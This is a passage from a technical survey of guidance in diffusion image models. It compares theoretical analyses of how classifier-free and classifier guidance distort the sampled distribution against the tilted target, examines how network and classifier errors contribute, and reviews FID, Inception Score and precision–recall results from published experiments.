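Pavasovic and colleagues estimate the overshoot at $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the mean. Since the mean is $\sqrt d$, this would be a shift of order 1, comparable to the width of the class, and would not vanish as $d$ grows. Their own formula for the displacement shows that this estimate is too large for the stochastic sampler.

For the deterministic sampler it is accurate. With $\sigma=1$ and $s=\sqrt d\,e^{-t}$, that sampler reduces to

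$$\frac{dq}{ds}=\gamma-(\gamma-1)\tanh(s\,q),\qquad s\ \text{from 0 to }\sqrt d .$$

This is the equation for Chidambaram and colleagues' two Gaussian classes, continued to a larger final value of $s$. Once $s\,q$ is well above 1, the guided sample moves at the same speed as an unguided one, so it keeps whatever extra distance it has gained, and there is no fresh noise to erase it. Solving the equation at $\gamma=4$ puts the median 1.3 class standard deviations too far out, whether $d$ is 1 or 10,000.

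So the sampler produces the correct distribution along $m$ only if it is stochastic. Pavasovic and colleagues write that their findings extend directly to flow matching, a closely related method whose samplers are usually deterministic. The argument about the late stage does extend, but a deterministic sampler does not lose the early displacement. In this model the remaining error affects only one of the $d$ directions, so it may be hard to notice in an image.

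### Guidance that depends on the size of the score difference

Many other guidance rules have the same high-dimensional limit. Pavasovic and colleagues consider the family

$$\nabla\log p_t(x|c)+\phi_t\big(\|D_t(x)\|\big)\,D_t(x),$$

where ordinary guidance has $\phi_t=\gamma-1$. They require $u\,\phi_t(u)$ to go to zero as $u$ does, so that guidance still disappears once the two scores agree. Their main proposal is a power law, $\phi_t(u)=(\gamma-1)u^\alpha$ with $\alpha>0$, and they set $\alpha=0.9$ in most experiments. It weakens guidance where the score difference is below 1 and strengthens it where the difference is above 1.

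In the five-dimensional simulation, power-law guidance gave spreads of 0.91 and 0.92, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 for ordinary guidance. Some of this gain may come from weaker guidance. In the paper's analysis, the score difference is below 1 almost everywhere in the model, so the power law guides less than ordinary guidance at the same nominal strength.

The theory does not determine the exponent either. The 2025 version of the paper used $u^{-\alpha}$, which strengthens guidance where the scores nearly agree. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, both forms satisfy the requirement. On the image model EDM2-S, power-law guidance with a positive exponent improved the FID from 2.29 to 1.93. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that a theory that assumes exact scores cannot explain why guidance improves images, and they suspect that the benefit is related to errors in the learned scores.

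### When the number of classes grows exponentially

Ventura and colleagues let the number of classes grow with the dimension as $M=e^{\kappa d}$ (they write $\beta$ for $\kappa$). Each class is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, centred at a random draw from $N(0,I)$, and the condition selects one class. They add noise of variance $t$ to the data without shrinking it.

The unconditional density at a noisy point is a sum of $M$ terms, one per class, and the effect of guidance depends on which terms dominate:

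- In the guided phase, the other classes together outweigh the requested one. They merge into what looks like a single Gaussian with variance $1+\sigma^2+t$ around the origin, so guidance pushes the sample outwards and narrows the distribution.
- In the conditional phase, the requested class outweighs all the others together. The conditional and unconditional scores then agree, and guidance has no effect.

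For an unguided sample, a short calculation gives the time of the transition between the two phases. Singling out one of $M$ classes takes $\ln M$ nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or $\kappa$ per dimension. A noisy sample carries $\tfrac12\ln\big(1+1/(\sigma^2+t)\big)$ nats per dimension about its centre. The requested class dominates once this exceeds $\kappa$, which for small $\kappa$ happens at $t\approx1/(2\kappa)$. Guidance moves the samples further from the competing classes, so the transition generally happens earlier in the run. Ventura and colleagues find that for small $\kappa$ the transition time scales as $\gamma/\kappa$.

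If the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially with $d$, $\kappa$ tends to zero and the transition moves to ever higher noise. The stochastic sampler then has nearly the whole run to erase the effect of the early push. This case includes two classes, as in Pavasovic and colleagues' model, and a number of classes that grows like a power of $d$. If $\kappa$ stays constant, the transition comes at a finite noise level or not at all, and some distortion remains however large $d$ is.

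When the transition never happens, the output is the same as for two Gaussians with variances $\sigma^2$ and $1+\sigma^2$. With $\rho=\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, stochastic guidance multiplies the class mean and the class variance by

$$\frac{1-\rho^{\gamma}}{1-\rho}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-\rho^{2\gamma-1}}{(2\gamma-1)(1-\rho)} .$$

An exact tilt would also change both. For $\sigma^2=0.5$ and $\gamma=3$, the multiples are as follows.

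| | Conditional | Tilted | Stochastic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Most of what Ventura and colleagues count as distortion in this regime is therefore the tilt that guidance is meant to apply. The rest is error, and it does not shrink as $d$ grows.

At smaller $\kappa$, the classes no longer overlap once the noise is gone. The tilted and conditional distributions then coincide, so any distortion is an error. But the distortion that Ventura and colleagues calculate is weak where the transition occurs. It also stops growing once $\gamma$ is large enough, because stronger guidance makes the transition happen earlier and leaves more time to correct the distortion.

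Their calculation replaces the fluctuating influence of the other classes with its average, so it is an approximation, not a proof. Simulation results came closer to the calculation as $d$ increased. They measure the shift in the mean as an average over dimensions, which can miss errors confined to a few directions. For instance, the deterministic sampler's shift of 1.3 standard deviations along $m$ would appear as only $1.3/\sqrt d$. Their finding of no distortion for a smaller number of classes therefore does not show that the whole distribution becomes correct.

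Ventura and colleagues also solve the case of a continuous condition that is jointly Gaussian with the data, as in Bradley and Nakkiran's example. The same two formulas hold in each direction, with $\rho$ now the ratio of the class variance to the population variance, and neither formula depends on the dimension. The mismatch also remains when the class is very narrow compared with the population. As $\rho$ approaches 0, guidance divides the variance by $2\gamma-1$, whereas the tilted distribution divides it by $\gamma$. A continuous condition always has neighbouring values that are almost the same, so its classes can never be well separated.

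To restore diversity, they propose starting with strong guidance and lowering $\gamma$ below 1 near the end. In their theory, a suitable schedule can push the mean outwards and still leave the variance larger than that of $p(x|c)$. They have not tested this on learned scores. Such a schedule would also move the variance away from the tilted distribution's, which in these models never exceeds that of $p(x|c)$ for $\gamma>1$.

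### Several modes within a class

A prompt such as "a dog" covers many kinds of picture. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) models this with a class made of several narrow Gaussians inside a population distributed as $N(0,I)$. The paper uses exact scores and the deterministic sampler, and divides the run into three stages.

In the noisiest stage, the score depends on the modes only through their weighted average $\bar\mu$. Guidance pulls samples towards $\gamma\bar\mu$, which is farther from the origin than $\bar\mu$, so their norms grow. The samples then separate into modes. For two modes at equal distance from the origin, Jin and colleagues prove that samples in a certain region always reach the weaker mode, and that this region does not depend on $\gamma$. But samples close enough to $k\bar\mu$, with $k>1$, all go to the stronger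 mode, and the radius within which this happens grows with $k$. Early guidance can therefore reduce the number of samples that reach the weaker mode by moving them away from the region that leads to it, though the theorems do not determine how many are diverted. In the last stage, guidance draws samples within one mode closer together.

Jin and colleagues predict that strong guidance removes whole kinds of picture early in the run and fine variation late in the run. Pavasovic and colleagues' model predicts no effect late in the run. The predictions differ because the models assume different populations. In Jin and colleagues' model, the population remains one smooth Gaussian down to zero noise, so the conditional and unconditional scores continue to differ, much as in Ventura and colleagues' guided phase.

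The tilted distribution also suppresses weaker modes. If two well-separated modes at equal distance from the origin have weights of 20% and 80%, an exact tilt at $\gamma=3$ would reduce the weaker mode's weight to 1.5% and make both modes narrower. Jin and colleagues compare guidance with ordinary conditional sampling, so their theorems do not establish whether guidance removes more diversity than an exact tilt would.

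*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) analyses high-dimensional mixtures with many components and concludes that guided samples crowd towards the edge only for "surface classes", those on the outside of the collection. Two classes on a line are both surface classes, which is why Chidambaram and colleagues always found the effect. An inner class has neighbours on every side, so the pushes from them can cancel, as they did for the middle one of Bradley and Nakkiran's three classes.

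This may benefit few classes in high dimension. If the centres are random draws from a Gaussian, nearly all lie on the outside of the collection unless their number is exponential in $d$. For a class on the outside, guidance tends to increase the sample's norm, as it does in Jin and colleagues' first stage. *Angle Domain Guidance* therefore proposes rotating the denoised estimate towards the condition and then restoring its norm.

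### Which case real data resemble

The models differ in how much information the condition carries and in the noise level at which a sample reveals it. Both can be read from the score difference. The conditional and unconditional densities obey the same Fokker–Planck equation, so noising brings them together at a known rate. Adding up this rate over the whole process gives

$$\tfrac12\int_0^T\beta_t\,\mathbb E\|D_t(x_t)\|^2\,dt=\mathbb E\Big[\ln\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}\Big],$$

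with both averages over samples of the class, noised on the left and clean on the right. For $M$ equally common classes that do not overlap, the right side is $\ln M$. With two classes, the total is 0.69 however large $d$ is. With $e^{\kappa d}$ classes, it is $\kappa$ for every dimension.

Ventura and colleagues suggest that text-to-image models may approach the exponential regime. But a real dataset has one fixed dimension, so the size of $\kappa$ matters rather than a growth rate. Prompts of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 carry at most 184 nats. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents an image by 16,384 numbers, which gives $\kappa=0.011$. In Ventura and colleagues' model, an unguided sample would reveal its prompt while the noise variance was still about 44 times the variance of the class centres. If the images effectively vary in only 200 directions, $\kappa$ is 0.92, and even clean images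 would not reveal their prompts unless $\sigma^2$ were below 0.19. The answer depends heavily on the effective dimension of images, which cannot be obtained from either theory.

Pavasovic and colleagues measured the score difference in simulated mixtures and in four image generators. In the mixtures, the difference grew larger and lasted longer as the number of classes increased from two to eight. In the generators, it rose and then fell during sampling, which they took as support for their two stages. But they rescaled the generators' curves to between 0 and 1, which hides the total difference. A rise and fall would also occur in Ventura and colleagues' model whenever the transition comes before the end of the run.

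It would be more informative to measure how much the prompt improves the denoising of held-out images at each noise level. For exact networks, knowing the prompt lowers the mean squared error of the noise prediction by $b_t^2\,\mathbb E\|D_t\|^2$, averaged over prompts. If the improvement were confined to noise levels at which the image is almost invisible, Pavasovic and colleagues' model would apply better. If it continued while details were forming, guidance would still be affecting the variation among images with the same prompt, as it does in the models of Ventura and Jin and their colleagues.

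## What errors in the learned score and classifier add

Training makes a score network accurate on average over noised training data, so large errors can remain where such data are rare. Guidance moves samples into these regions even when the scores are exact. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes centred at 1 and $-1$, deterministic guidance at $\gamma=11$ puts half of the samples beyond 3.7, where the requested class has only about 0.35% of its mass. If the conditional network had a squared error of 1 everywhere beyond 3.7, its average squared error at low noise would rise by only about 0.0035, but half of the guided samples would be heading into that region.

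### A small score error that strands the sample

Chidambaram and colleagues proved this for the deterministic sampler and two classes, uniform on $[1,2]$ and $[-2,-1]$. In their construction, both score estimates are exact below a point $R > 2$. Above $R$, both equal $-x$, the score of a standard Gaussian, which is correct at full noise but poor near the end of the run. Noised training data rarely lie above $R$, so the average squared error shrinks faster than exponentially as $R$ grows.

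Above $R$ the guided score is $\gamma(-x)+(1-\gamma)(-x)=-x$. The deterministic sampler's velocity is proportional to the sum of $x$ and the guided score. This sum is zero above $R$, so a sample that reaches $R$ stops there. The faulty estimates remove the pull that would have brought it back to its class near the end of the run.

If the extra guidance $w=\gamma-1$ is large enough, the probability that a trajectory fails to reach $\ln(w)/32$ is at most $e^{-w/8}$. Setting $R=\ln(w)/32$ therefore leaves almost all the samples at a point outside the data. This happens for any allowed error, however small, if the guidance is strong enough.

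The theorem shows only that some estimates with a small error fail. A network with the same average error in a different place might do no harm. The stranding point lies outside the data only if $\ln(w)/32>2$, which requires $w$ to exceed $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$. The construction also depends on the sampler. With the same estimates, the stochastic sampler would drift back towards the data from $R$, because it uses the full score while the deterministic sampler uses half of it.

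Strong guidance matters here only because it moves the sample above $R$, where both estimates are bad. It also multiplies their errors, but the two errors are nearly the same there, so the multiplied errors almost cancel.

### Pixels outside the valid range

A sample outside the support of the data is evidence of network error or coarse steps, because the mismatch between guidance and the tilted distribution can't produce one. With exact scores and small steps, the density of stochastic guidance is the data density times other factors, so it is zero wherever the data density is zero.

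Chidambaram and colleagues looked for such samples on ImageNet. They used the unconditional 256-by-256-pixel model and the classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol released, sampled in 25 deterministic steps, and measured how far pixel values fell outside the range from 0 to 255. The largest guidance strength they tried that caused no overflow was $\gamma=5$, and they thought its images looked best. Stronger guidance produced visual oddities, and weaker guidance often failed to produce the intended class.

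They judged the images by eye and call the experiment a minimal demonstration. They used only 25 steps, so some of the overflow may come from discretization error rather than from errors in the networks. They found no overshoot and return, even at $\gamma=25$, but they checked only one direction, estimated from 50 images on each side.

### Accurate probabilities with wrong gradients

Classifier guidance has its own problem because training fits the classifier's probabilities, but the sampler uses their gradient. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Its excess over the lowest achievable value is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, and neither the loss nor this excess involves a gradient.

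Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, exploit this by adding a fine ripple to a perfect classifier:

$$\hat p_n(c|x)=p(c|x)\,\big(1+\delta_n\sin(n x_1)\big),$$

where $x_1$ is the first coordinate of $x$. They apply the ripple only where $p(c|x)$ is safely below 1, and rescale the other labels' probabilities so that the total stays at 1. The ripple changes the probability by a fraction of at most $\delta_n$, but it changes the gradient of the log-probability by

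$$\frac{n\,\delta_n\cos(n x_1)}{1+\delta_n\sin(n x_1)}.$$

With $\delta_n=1/n$, the probabilities converge to the true ones as $n$ grows, but the gradient error stays the same size. With $\delta_n=1/\sqrt n$, the probabilities still converge, but the gradient error grows without limit.

They tested this on a 50-dimensional Gaussian with two labels, where the probability of the requested label is $0.5+0.3\tanh(x_1)$. With $\delta_n=1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1000 cut the KL divergence from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.34. The typical error was therefore 0.59, while the true gradient never exceeds 0.67. This classifier is almost perfect as measured by its training loss, but its gradient is nearly useless as a point-by-point estimate.

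Sahu and colleagues measured only the gradient in this experiment, so it is less clear whether the samples would be worse. A very fine ripple pushes a moving sample forwards and backwards in quick succession. These pushes should largely cancel in the stochastic sampler if the steps are small enough. The deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise to carry a sample across a ripple, so the sample could get caught in one.

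Classifier-free guidance avoids this gap because its loss compares noise predictions and so penalises errors in the scores directly. The loss still averages over noised training data, so the scores can remain inaccurate in regions where such data is rare.

### When a low cross-entropy is enough

A classifier without fine ripples can't hide a large gradient error behind a small loss, and Sahu and colleagues proved a bound of this kind. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the excess cross-entropy at noise level $t$. They assume the following:

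- The data lie within some distance $r$ of the origin, as images with bounded pixel values do.
- The predicted probability of $c$ has continuous second derivatives. The gradient of its logarithm is no longer than $2a_t r/b_t^2$, and the sum of the second derivatives of its logarithm is at most $2a_t^2r^2/b_t^4$ in size.
- For nearly all noisy samples of the class, these two quantities are also at most of order $\sqrt d/b_t$ and $d/b_t^2$.
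- The requested class has positive probability, and $\varepsilon\le p(c)/\sqrt2$.

The true likelihood meets the smoothness conditions, because adding noise smooths it. Under these assumptions, the gradient error averaged over noisy samples of the class satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(c|x_t)-\nabla\log\hat p_t(c|x_t)\big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{b_t^2\,p(c)}\,\big(d+\text{logarithmic terms}\big),$$

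with $C$ a constant. The bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and not to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving it takes a fourfold reduction in excess cross-entropy. Sahu and colleagues also constructed an example that meets every assumption and has an error of at least a constant times $\varepsilon$, so nobody can improve this rate without assuming more.

Few practical classifiers are likely to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. For one of 1000 equally common classes, the last assumption requires an excess cross-entropy below $5\times10^{-7}$ nats. For one of ten classes, the limit is 0.005 nats, which is more reasonable. Sahu and colleagues concede that the third assumption may fail for typical deep networks. The theorem is more useful for deciding what to look for in a classifier than for guaranteeing that an existing one works.

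At $\gamma=1$, the bound implies that the stochastic sampler's output is close to $p(x|c)$, the intended distribution, if the errors in the score and in the classifier's gradient are small and the steps are fine enough. For $\gamma>1$, Sahu and colleagues bound the distance to the output of the same guided sampler with exact networks. That output does not follow the tilted distribution, so their result does not guarantee samples close to the target.

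The bound for $\gamma>1$ also weakens quickly as $\gamma$ grows, because it multiplies the classifier's error by $\gamma^2/p(c)^\gamma$. The denominator reflects how much guidance can oversample regions where data are rare. With exact scores, stochastic guidance can make a region up to $1/p(c)^\gamma$ times as common in its samples as in ordinary noised data, and these may be the regions where the networks are least accurate. For ten equally common classes and $\gamma=4$, this factor is 10,000. This is the worst case, and typical errors may be far smaller.

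Sahu and colleagues then compared two classifiers of noised handwritten digits that had the same architecture but different activation functions. One used smooth functions (GELU and tanh), and the other used functions with kinks (ReLU and Hardtanh). They performed almost equally well, with accuracies of 86.7% and 86.1% and cross-entropies of 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth classifier had much smaller gradients and second derivatives, and when it guided generation, a separate classifier recognised more of the digits as the ones requested. This supports choosing classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy, but the evidence comes from one pair of networks on an easy dataset, and the share of recognised digits does not measure how far the distribution of samples is from $p(x|c)$.

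### Linear and nonlinear classifiers on one-dimensional data

Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, showed the classifier's influence by plotting whole trajectories. Their data were two narrow classes, $N(-1,0.05)$ and $N(1,0.05)$. They trained one unconditional diffusion model and guided it with two classifiers, starting from the same noise. The nonlinear classifier was a small neural network, and the linear one was a single linear layer that received the noisy sample and the time step.

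The two classifiers produced entirely different trajectories. At $\gamma=1$, a considerable share of the samples guided by the linear classifier ended in the wrong class. The exact formula shows why such a classifier struggles. The true log-odds of the class at 1 are

$$\frac{2a_t\,x}{0.05\,a_t^2+b_t^2},$$

so their slope rises from 0.2 when $a_t=0.1$ to 40 when the noise is gone. The linear classifier has to use one slope for all noise levels. If it settles on a compromise, its push is too weak near the end of the run.

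In a two-dimensional test with linear classifiers, many samples again landed in the wrong class at $\gamma=1$. Raising $\gamma$ to 5 or even 400 put most samples in the right class but left some outliers. Here a larger $\gamma$ makes up for a classifier whose gradient is too small, which may also be part of why Dhariwal and Nichol needed to scale their classifier's gradient.

With either classifier, increasing $\gamma$ bent the trajectories away from the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely. Classifier-free guidance did the same. In the peer-reviewed version, which has the same title, Zhao and Schwing (2026) limit this claim to one-dimensional data. With two classes, the exact gradient also points away from the boundary, so the push itself is not a network error.

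Zhao and Schwing also tested whether an unconditional model plus a classifier matches a model trained directly on the classes, as it should at $\gamma=1$. They generated 20,000 samples each way from identical starting noise, for class centres at $\pm1$, $\pm0.5$ and $\pm0.1$, and recorded the difference at every step. The two sets of trajectories did not coincide.

They blame the discrepancy on an assumption in Dhariwal and Nichol's derivation, that noising works the same way whether or not one knows the class. But this assumption holds by construction, because the added noise is drawn without using the label. Bayes' rule then makes the two scores exactly equal at every noise level. The discrepancy must therefore come from the three trained networks or from the finite steps, and we can't tell which from this test because every score in it is learned. Repeating the test with exact scores,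 which are easy to write down for these data, would show which is responsible.

Another comparison in the same study isolates network error better. Classifier-free guidance at $\gamma=2.5$ distorted the trajectories considerably, while classifier guidance at $\gamma=4$ changed them little. If the networks were exact, both methods would follow the same guided score at a given strength, so classifier guidance at $\gamma=4$ would distort the trajectories more. Zhao and Schwing suspect the cause is the random removal of the condition during training, but did not test this.

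For images, Zhao and Schwing trained a second model to move generated samples towards similar real ones, expecting it to help mainly near decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it improved the FID from 10.75 to 6.18 at $\gamma=2.75$ but worsened it from 5.10 to 5.72 at $\gamma=1.75$. Plain conditional sampling scored 1.85. Because FID compares generated images with real ones, moving samples towards real images should improve it wherever the bad samples lie, so the improvement is weak evidence that decision boundaries matter. The results on ImageNet were unsatisfactory, which Zhao and Schwing attributed to the lack of a good measure of similarity.

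### Calibrating the classifier

A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Overconfidence harms guidance because the gradient of $\log p(c|x)$ fades as the probability approaches 1. If the classifier assigns a probability near 1 while the image is still half-formed, the guidance fades too early.

In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) fine-tuned the type of classifier Dhariwal and Nichol used, adding a loss meant to improve calibration. On 10,000 ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, FID improved from 6.15 to 5.94. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.77 to 0.79. Recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, fell from 0.68 to 0.66, so the improvement came with some loss of variety.

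It is not obvious that better calibration caused the gain. For each image, the extra loss is

$$\sqrt{(\text{confidence}-\text{correctness})^2+\beta},$$

where correctness is 1 or 0 and $\beta$ is a smoothing constant. If $\beta$ is small, this loss is lowest at full confidence whenever the classifier is right more than half the time, which would encourage overconfidence. Only a larger $\beta$ makes it reward honest probabilities. Calibration also concerns the values of the probabilities and not their slopes, so a finely rippled classifier could be almost perfectly calibrated and still have the wrong gradient.

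Javid and colleagues also tried to keep the classifier from becoming certain too early, without retraining anything. They applied ordinary image classifiers to the denoised estimate and added a term that keeps the predicted label probabilities close to a fixed mixture of 90% uniform and 10% requested class. With 50,000 images, the best variant improved the FID from 2.37 to 2.27 for one classifier and from 2.19 to 2.13 for a larger one, with slightly higher recall for both. Like DPS, this method evaluates the likelihood at a single denoised estimate, so it would have an approximation error even with a perfect classifier. The added term also changes the guidance itself, so the better FID does not mean that the samples are closer to the tilted distribution.

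## What measurements on trained image generators show

The tilted distribution of real photographs cannot be computed, because nobody knows their density or the exact probability that a photograph fits a prompt. Experiments on image generators can therefore show how the output changes with $\gamma$, but not how far it is from the target. Most experiments compare guided images with real images or unguided samples, both of which represent the conditional distribution. That distribution is the target only at $\gamma=1$, so at other values even exact samples from the tilted distribution would differ from it.

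### What the image metrics measure

The usual metrics all depend on a second network that turns images into features or label probabilities. FID fits one Gaussian to the features of the generated images and another to those of real images. If the Gaussians have means $m_1,m_2$ and covariances $S_1,S_2$, then

$$\text{FID}=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

In one dimension, the Fréchet distance used by FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, conditioned on the centre of the data with $\gamma=3$, the distance from the class distribution is 0.086 for the exact tilted distribution, 0.142 for the stochastic sampler's output and 0.25 for the deterministic sampler's. So a rise in FID with $\gamma$ doesn't show that guidance has missed its target, because FID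 would also rise if the target were sampled perfectly.

The Inception Score uses the label probabilities $p(y|x)$ that an image classifier assigns to each generated image, and their average $p(y)$ over all of them:

$$\text{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb E_x\,\text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

The Inception Score is high when the classifier is sure about each image and the images cover many labels. If the images cover ImageNet's 1000 classes evenly, dividing 1000 by the score gives the effective number of labels that remain plausible for a typical image, so a score of 100 corresponds to ten labels. The score does not measure variety within a class. Dhariwal and Nichol point out that a model that memorised a small part of the dataset could still score well.

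Precision and recall depend on which regions of feature space the real and generated images occupy. Researchers usually estimate each region by drawing a ball around every image, just large enough to reach one of its near neighbours. Stray images get large balls, which can make a poor model's recall look too high.

As $\gamma$ grows, an exact sampler of the tilted distribution would produce images that are easier to classify and less varied, so its Inception Score would generally rise and its recall fall. Apart from sampling noise, its FID would be lowest at $\gamma=1$. The same is true of guidance with perfect networks, because it is exact at $\gamma=1$. If FID improves above $\gamma=1$, the cause must be something absent from both cases, and network error is the obvious candidate.

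### Trade-offs in the first guided models

Dhariwal and Nichol reported these metrics for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. They guided one model trained without labels and one trained with them.

| Model | Classifier factor s | γ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
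| Unconditional | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 1 | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

With exact networks, the rows for $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$ would have nearly the same scores, because requesting every class at its usual frequency reproduces the whole dataset, but their FIDs range from 10.94 to 33.03. Power error can't contribute to this spread, so it must come from the networks and the finite steps. The spread is much larger than any effect guidance had on the conditional model. The settings with $\gamma=10$ and $\gamma=11$ are also almost equal in strength, yet their Inception Scores are 95 and 284, so the nominal strength is a poor guide to the output unless one also knows which networks produced it.

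Changing only the classifier also changes precision and recall. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares an ordinary classifier with a robust one, meaning one trained to withstand adversarial attacks. At $s=1$ the ordinary classifier gave a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.53, and the robust one gave 0.82 and 0.56. At $s=4$ the ordinary classifier gave 0.86 and 0.37, and the robust one gave 0.89 and 0.39. The robust classifier did at least as well on both metrics at all five strengths. Two exact classifiers would have given identical results, so some of the variety lost under guidance in practice is due to the classifier and not to the power.

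Ho and Salimans measured classifier-free guidance at finer intervals. These are their results for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps.

| γ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

(The paper's text describes FID as falling steadily between the strength with the best FID and the one with the best Inception Score, but its table shows FID rising.) By the conversion above, the effective number of labels per image drops from about 12 to 2.4. A tilt would make the Inception Score rise and the FID worsen beyond $\gamma=1.3$, though not necessarily by the measured amounts. It would not improve the FID from 7.27 at $\gamma=1$ to 2.43 at $\gamma=1.3$. Coarse steps explain little of that improvement, since quadrupling the number of steps to 1024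 left the FID at 7.22 for $\gamma=1$ and 2.43 for $\gamma=1.3$.

If guidance improves FID by making up for errors, worse models should need more of it. The two papers together allow a rough check.

| Model | FID at γ = 1 | γ with the best FID | FID there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Salimans, 64 pixels | 1.80 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, 128 pixels | 5.91 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Ho and Salimans, 128 pixels | 7.27 | 1.3 | 2.43 |
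| Dhariwal and Nichol, 256 pixels | 10.94 | 2 | 4.59 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, 512 pixels | 23.24 | 5 | 7.72 |

Within each paper, the best guidance strength rises with the unguided FID, as one would expect if guidance corrects model errors. But this pattern rests on only five models, resolution rises along with the error, and Dhariwal and Nichol tried just three strengths at 128 and 256 pixels.

Their results with fewer steps suggest the same thing. When they replaced 250 stochastic steps with 25 deterministic ones, the best $\gamma$ rose from 1.5 to 2.25 at 128 pixels, from 2 to 3.5 at 256 and from 5 to 10 at 512. In the Gaussian example, the deterministic sampler narrows the distribution more than the stochastic one at the same $\gamma$, so if the goal were a fixed amount of sharpening, the best $\gamma$ should have fallen. Offsetting the errors of coarse steps would explain the rise, although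 the experiment changed the sampler and the number of steps together.

### Tests of specific predictions

In the ImageNet test by Chidambaram and colleagues, which showed no overshoot and return, the best strength for tigers appeared to be $\gamma=5$. The same strength worked well for peacocks. For killer whales and porcupines, pixel values already left the valid range at $\gamma=5$, so the researchers expect the best value to lie between 1 and 5. For basketballs, the overflow did not grow steadily with the strength, the images were poor at every strength, and the samples moved backwards along the line that was supposed to lead from the other classes to basketballs. The researchers conclude that this line was probably useless for this class.

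Ventura and colleagues looked for the shifted means and lost variety of their theory in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts at several strengths and extracted features with two standard image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. The average features for a prompt moved further from their unguided value as the strength grew. For variety they used the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

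where $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the features along their principal directions. It equals $n$ if $n$ directions vary equally and 1 if a single direction carries all the variation. The ratio fell with increasing guidance.

This fall in the ratio shows that the remaining variation concentrates in fewer directions. They read it as shrinkage of the distribution, but halving every variance would leave the ratio unchanged. In their own mixture model, guidance shrinks all directions of a class by the same factor, so the ratio would not change. The concentration can occur in the Gaussian models, where guidance affects each direction differently. Since the reference was the unguided output, an exact tilt could also explain both trends.

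Pfrommer and colleagues tested their closed form in more detail on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer text-to-image model FLUX.2 Klein, and ImageNet models they trained themselves. They used deterministic sampling throughout, as in their theory. For each of four classes and four prompts, they drew 10,000 images at every strength from $\gamma=0$ to $\gamma=12$, using the same starting noises each time. They then grouped the images at $\gamma=1$ into clusters and followed each cluster as the strength changed.

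According to the formula, guidance magnifies whatever sets a cluster apart from the centre. One test of this used a line from the average unconditional image to the cluster's average at $\gamma=12$. Stronger guidance moved the samples along this line and had no net effect along randomly chosen directions. This test is lenient because the line ends where the samples are at $\gamma=12$ and the random directions are perpendicular to it, so the choice of directions largely guaranteed the result at the highest strength. A more demanding test would check whether the offset grows in proportion to $\gamma$, as the formula requires.

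The shape of the clusters is more informative. In the closed form, each mode has a longer tail on the side facing the centre, whereas the modes of the tilted distribution for the same model are almost symmetric. Pfrommer and colleagues rescaled every cluster to the same mean and variance, to remove the effects of magnification, and found that strong guidance did produce a longer inner tail. This result agrees with their account and not with an exact tilt of their model distributions, but other explanations are possible. Samples that crowd against an outer edge, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem, also leave a longer tail on the inner side.

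### Which of two modes grows

The closed form also predicts that guidance favours the kind of image the sampler produces from zero starting noise. Such noise never occurs in training, and with some prompts real networks turn it into flat or striped images. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore started from ordinary noise and removed its coarse structure by deleting the lowest 75% of spatial frequencies in each direction. The resulting images had typical, centred compositions.

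They tested the prediction on FLUX.2 Klein with prompts that leave one choice open, such as whether an animal faces left or right, or what colour a flower is. For each prompt, they generated images from 512 starting noises at strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12. A vision-language model then classified the images. For left-right questions, it also classified their mirror images to cancel any bias toward one side. Of 54 candidate prompts, they kept the 29 with enough clear classifications and at least 15% of the images in the rarer mode. They made a prediction only if eight images made from the altered noise all showed the same mode.

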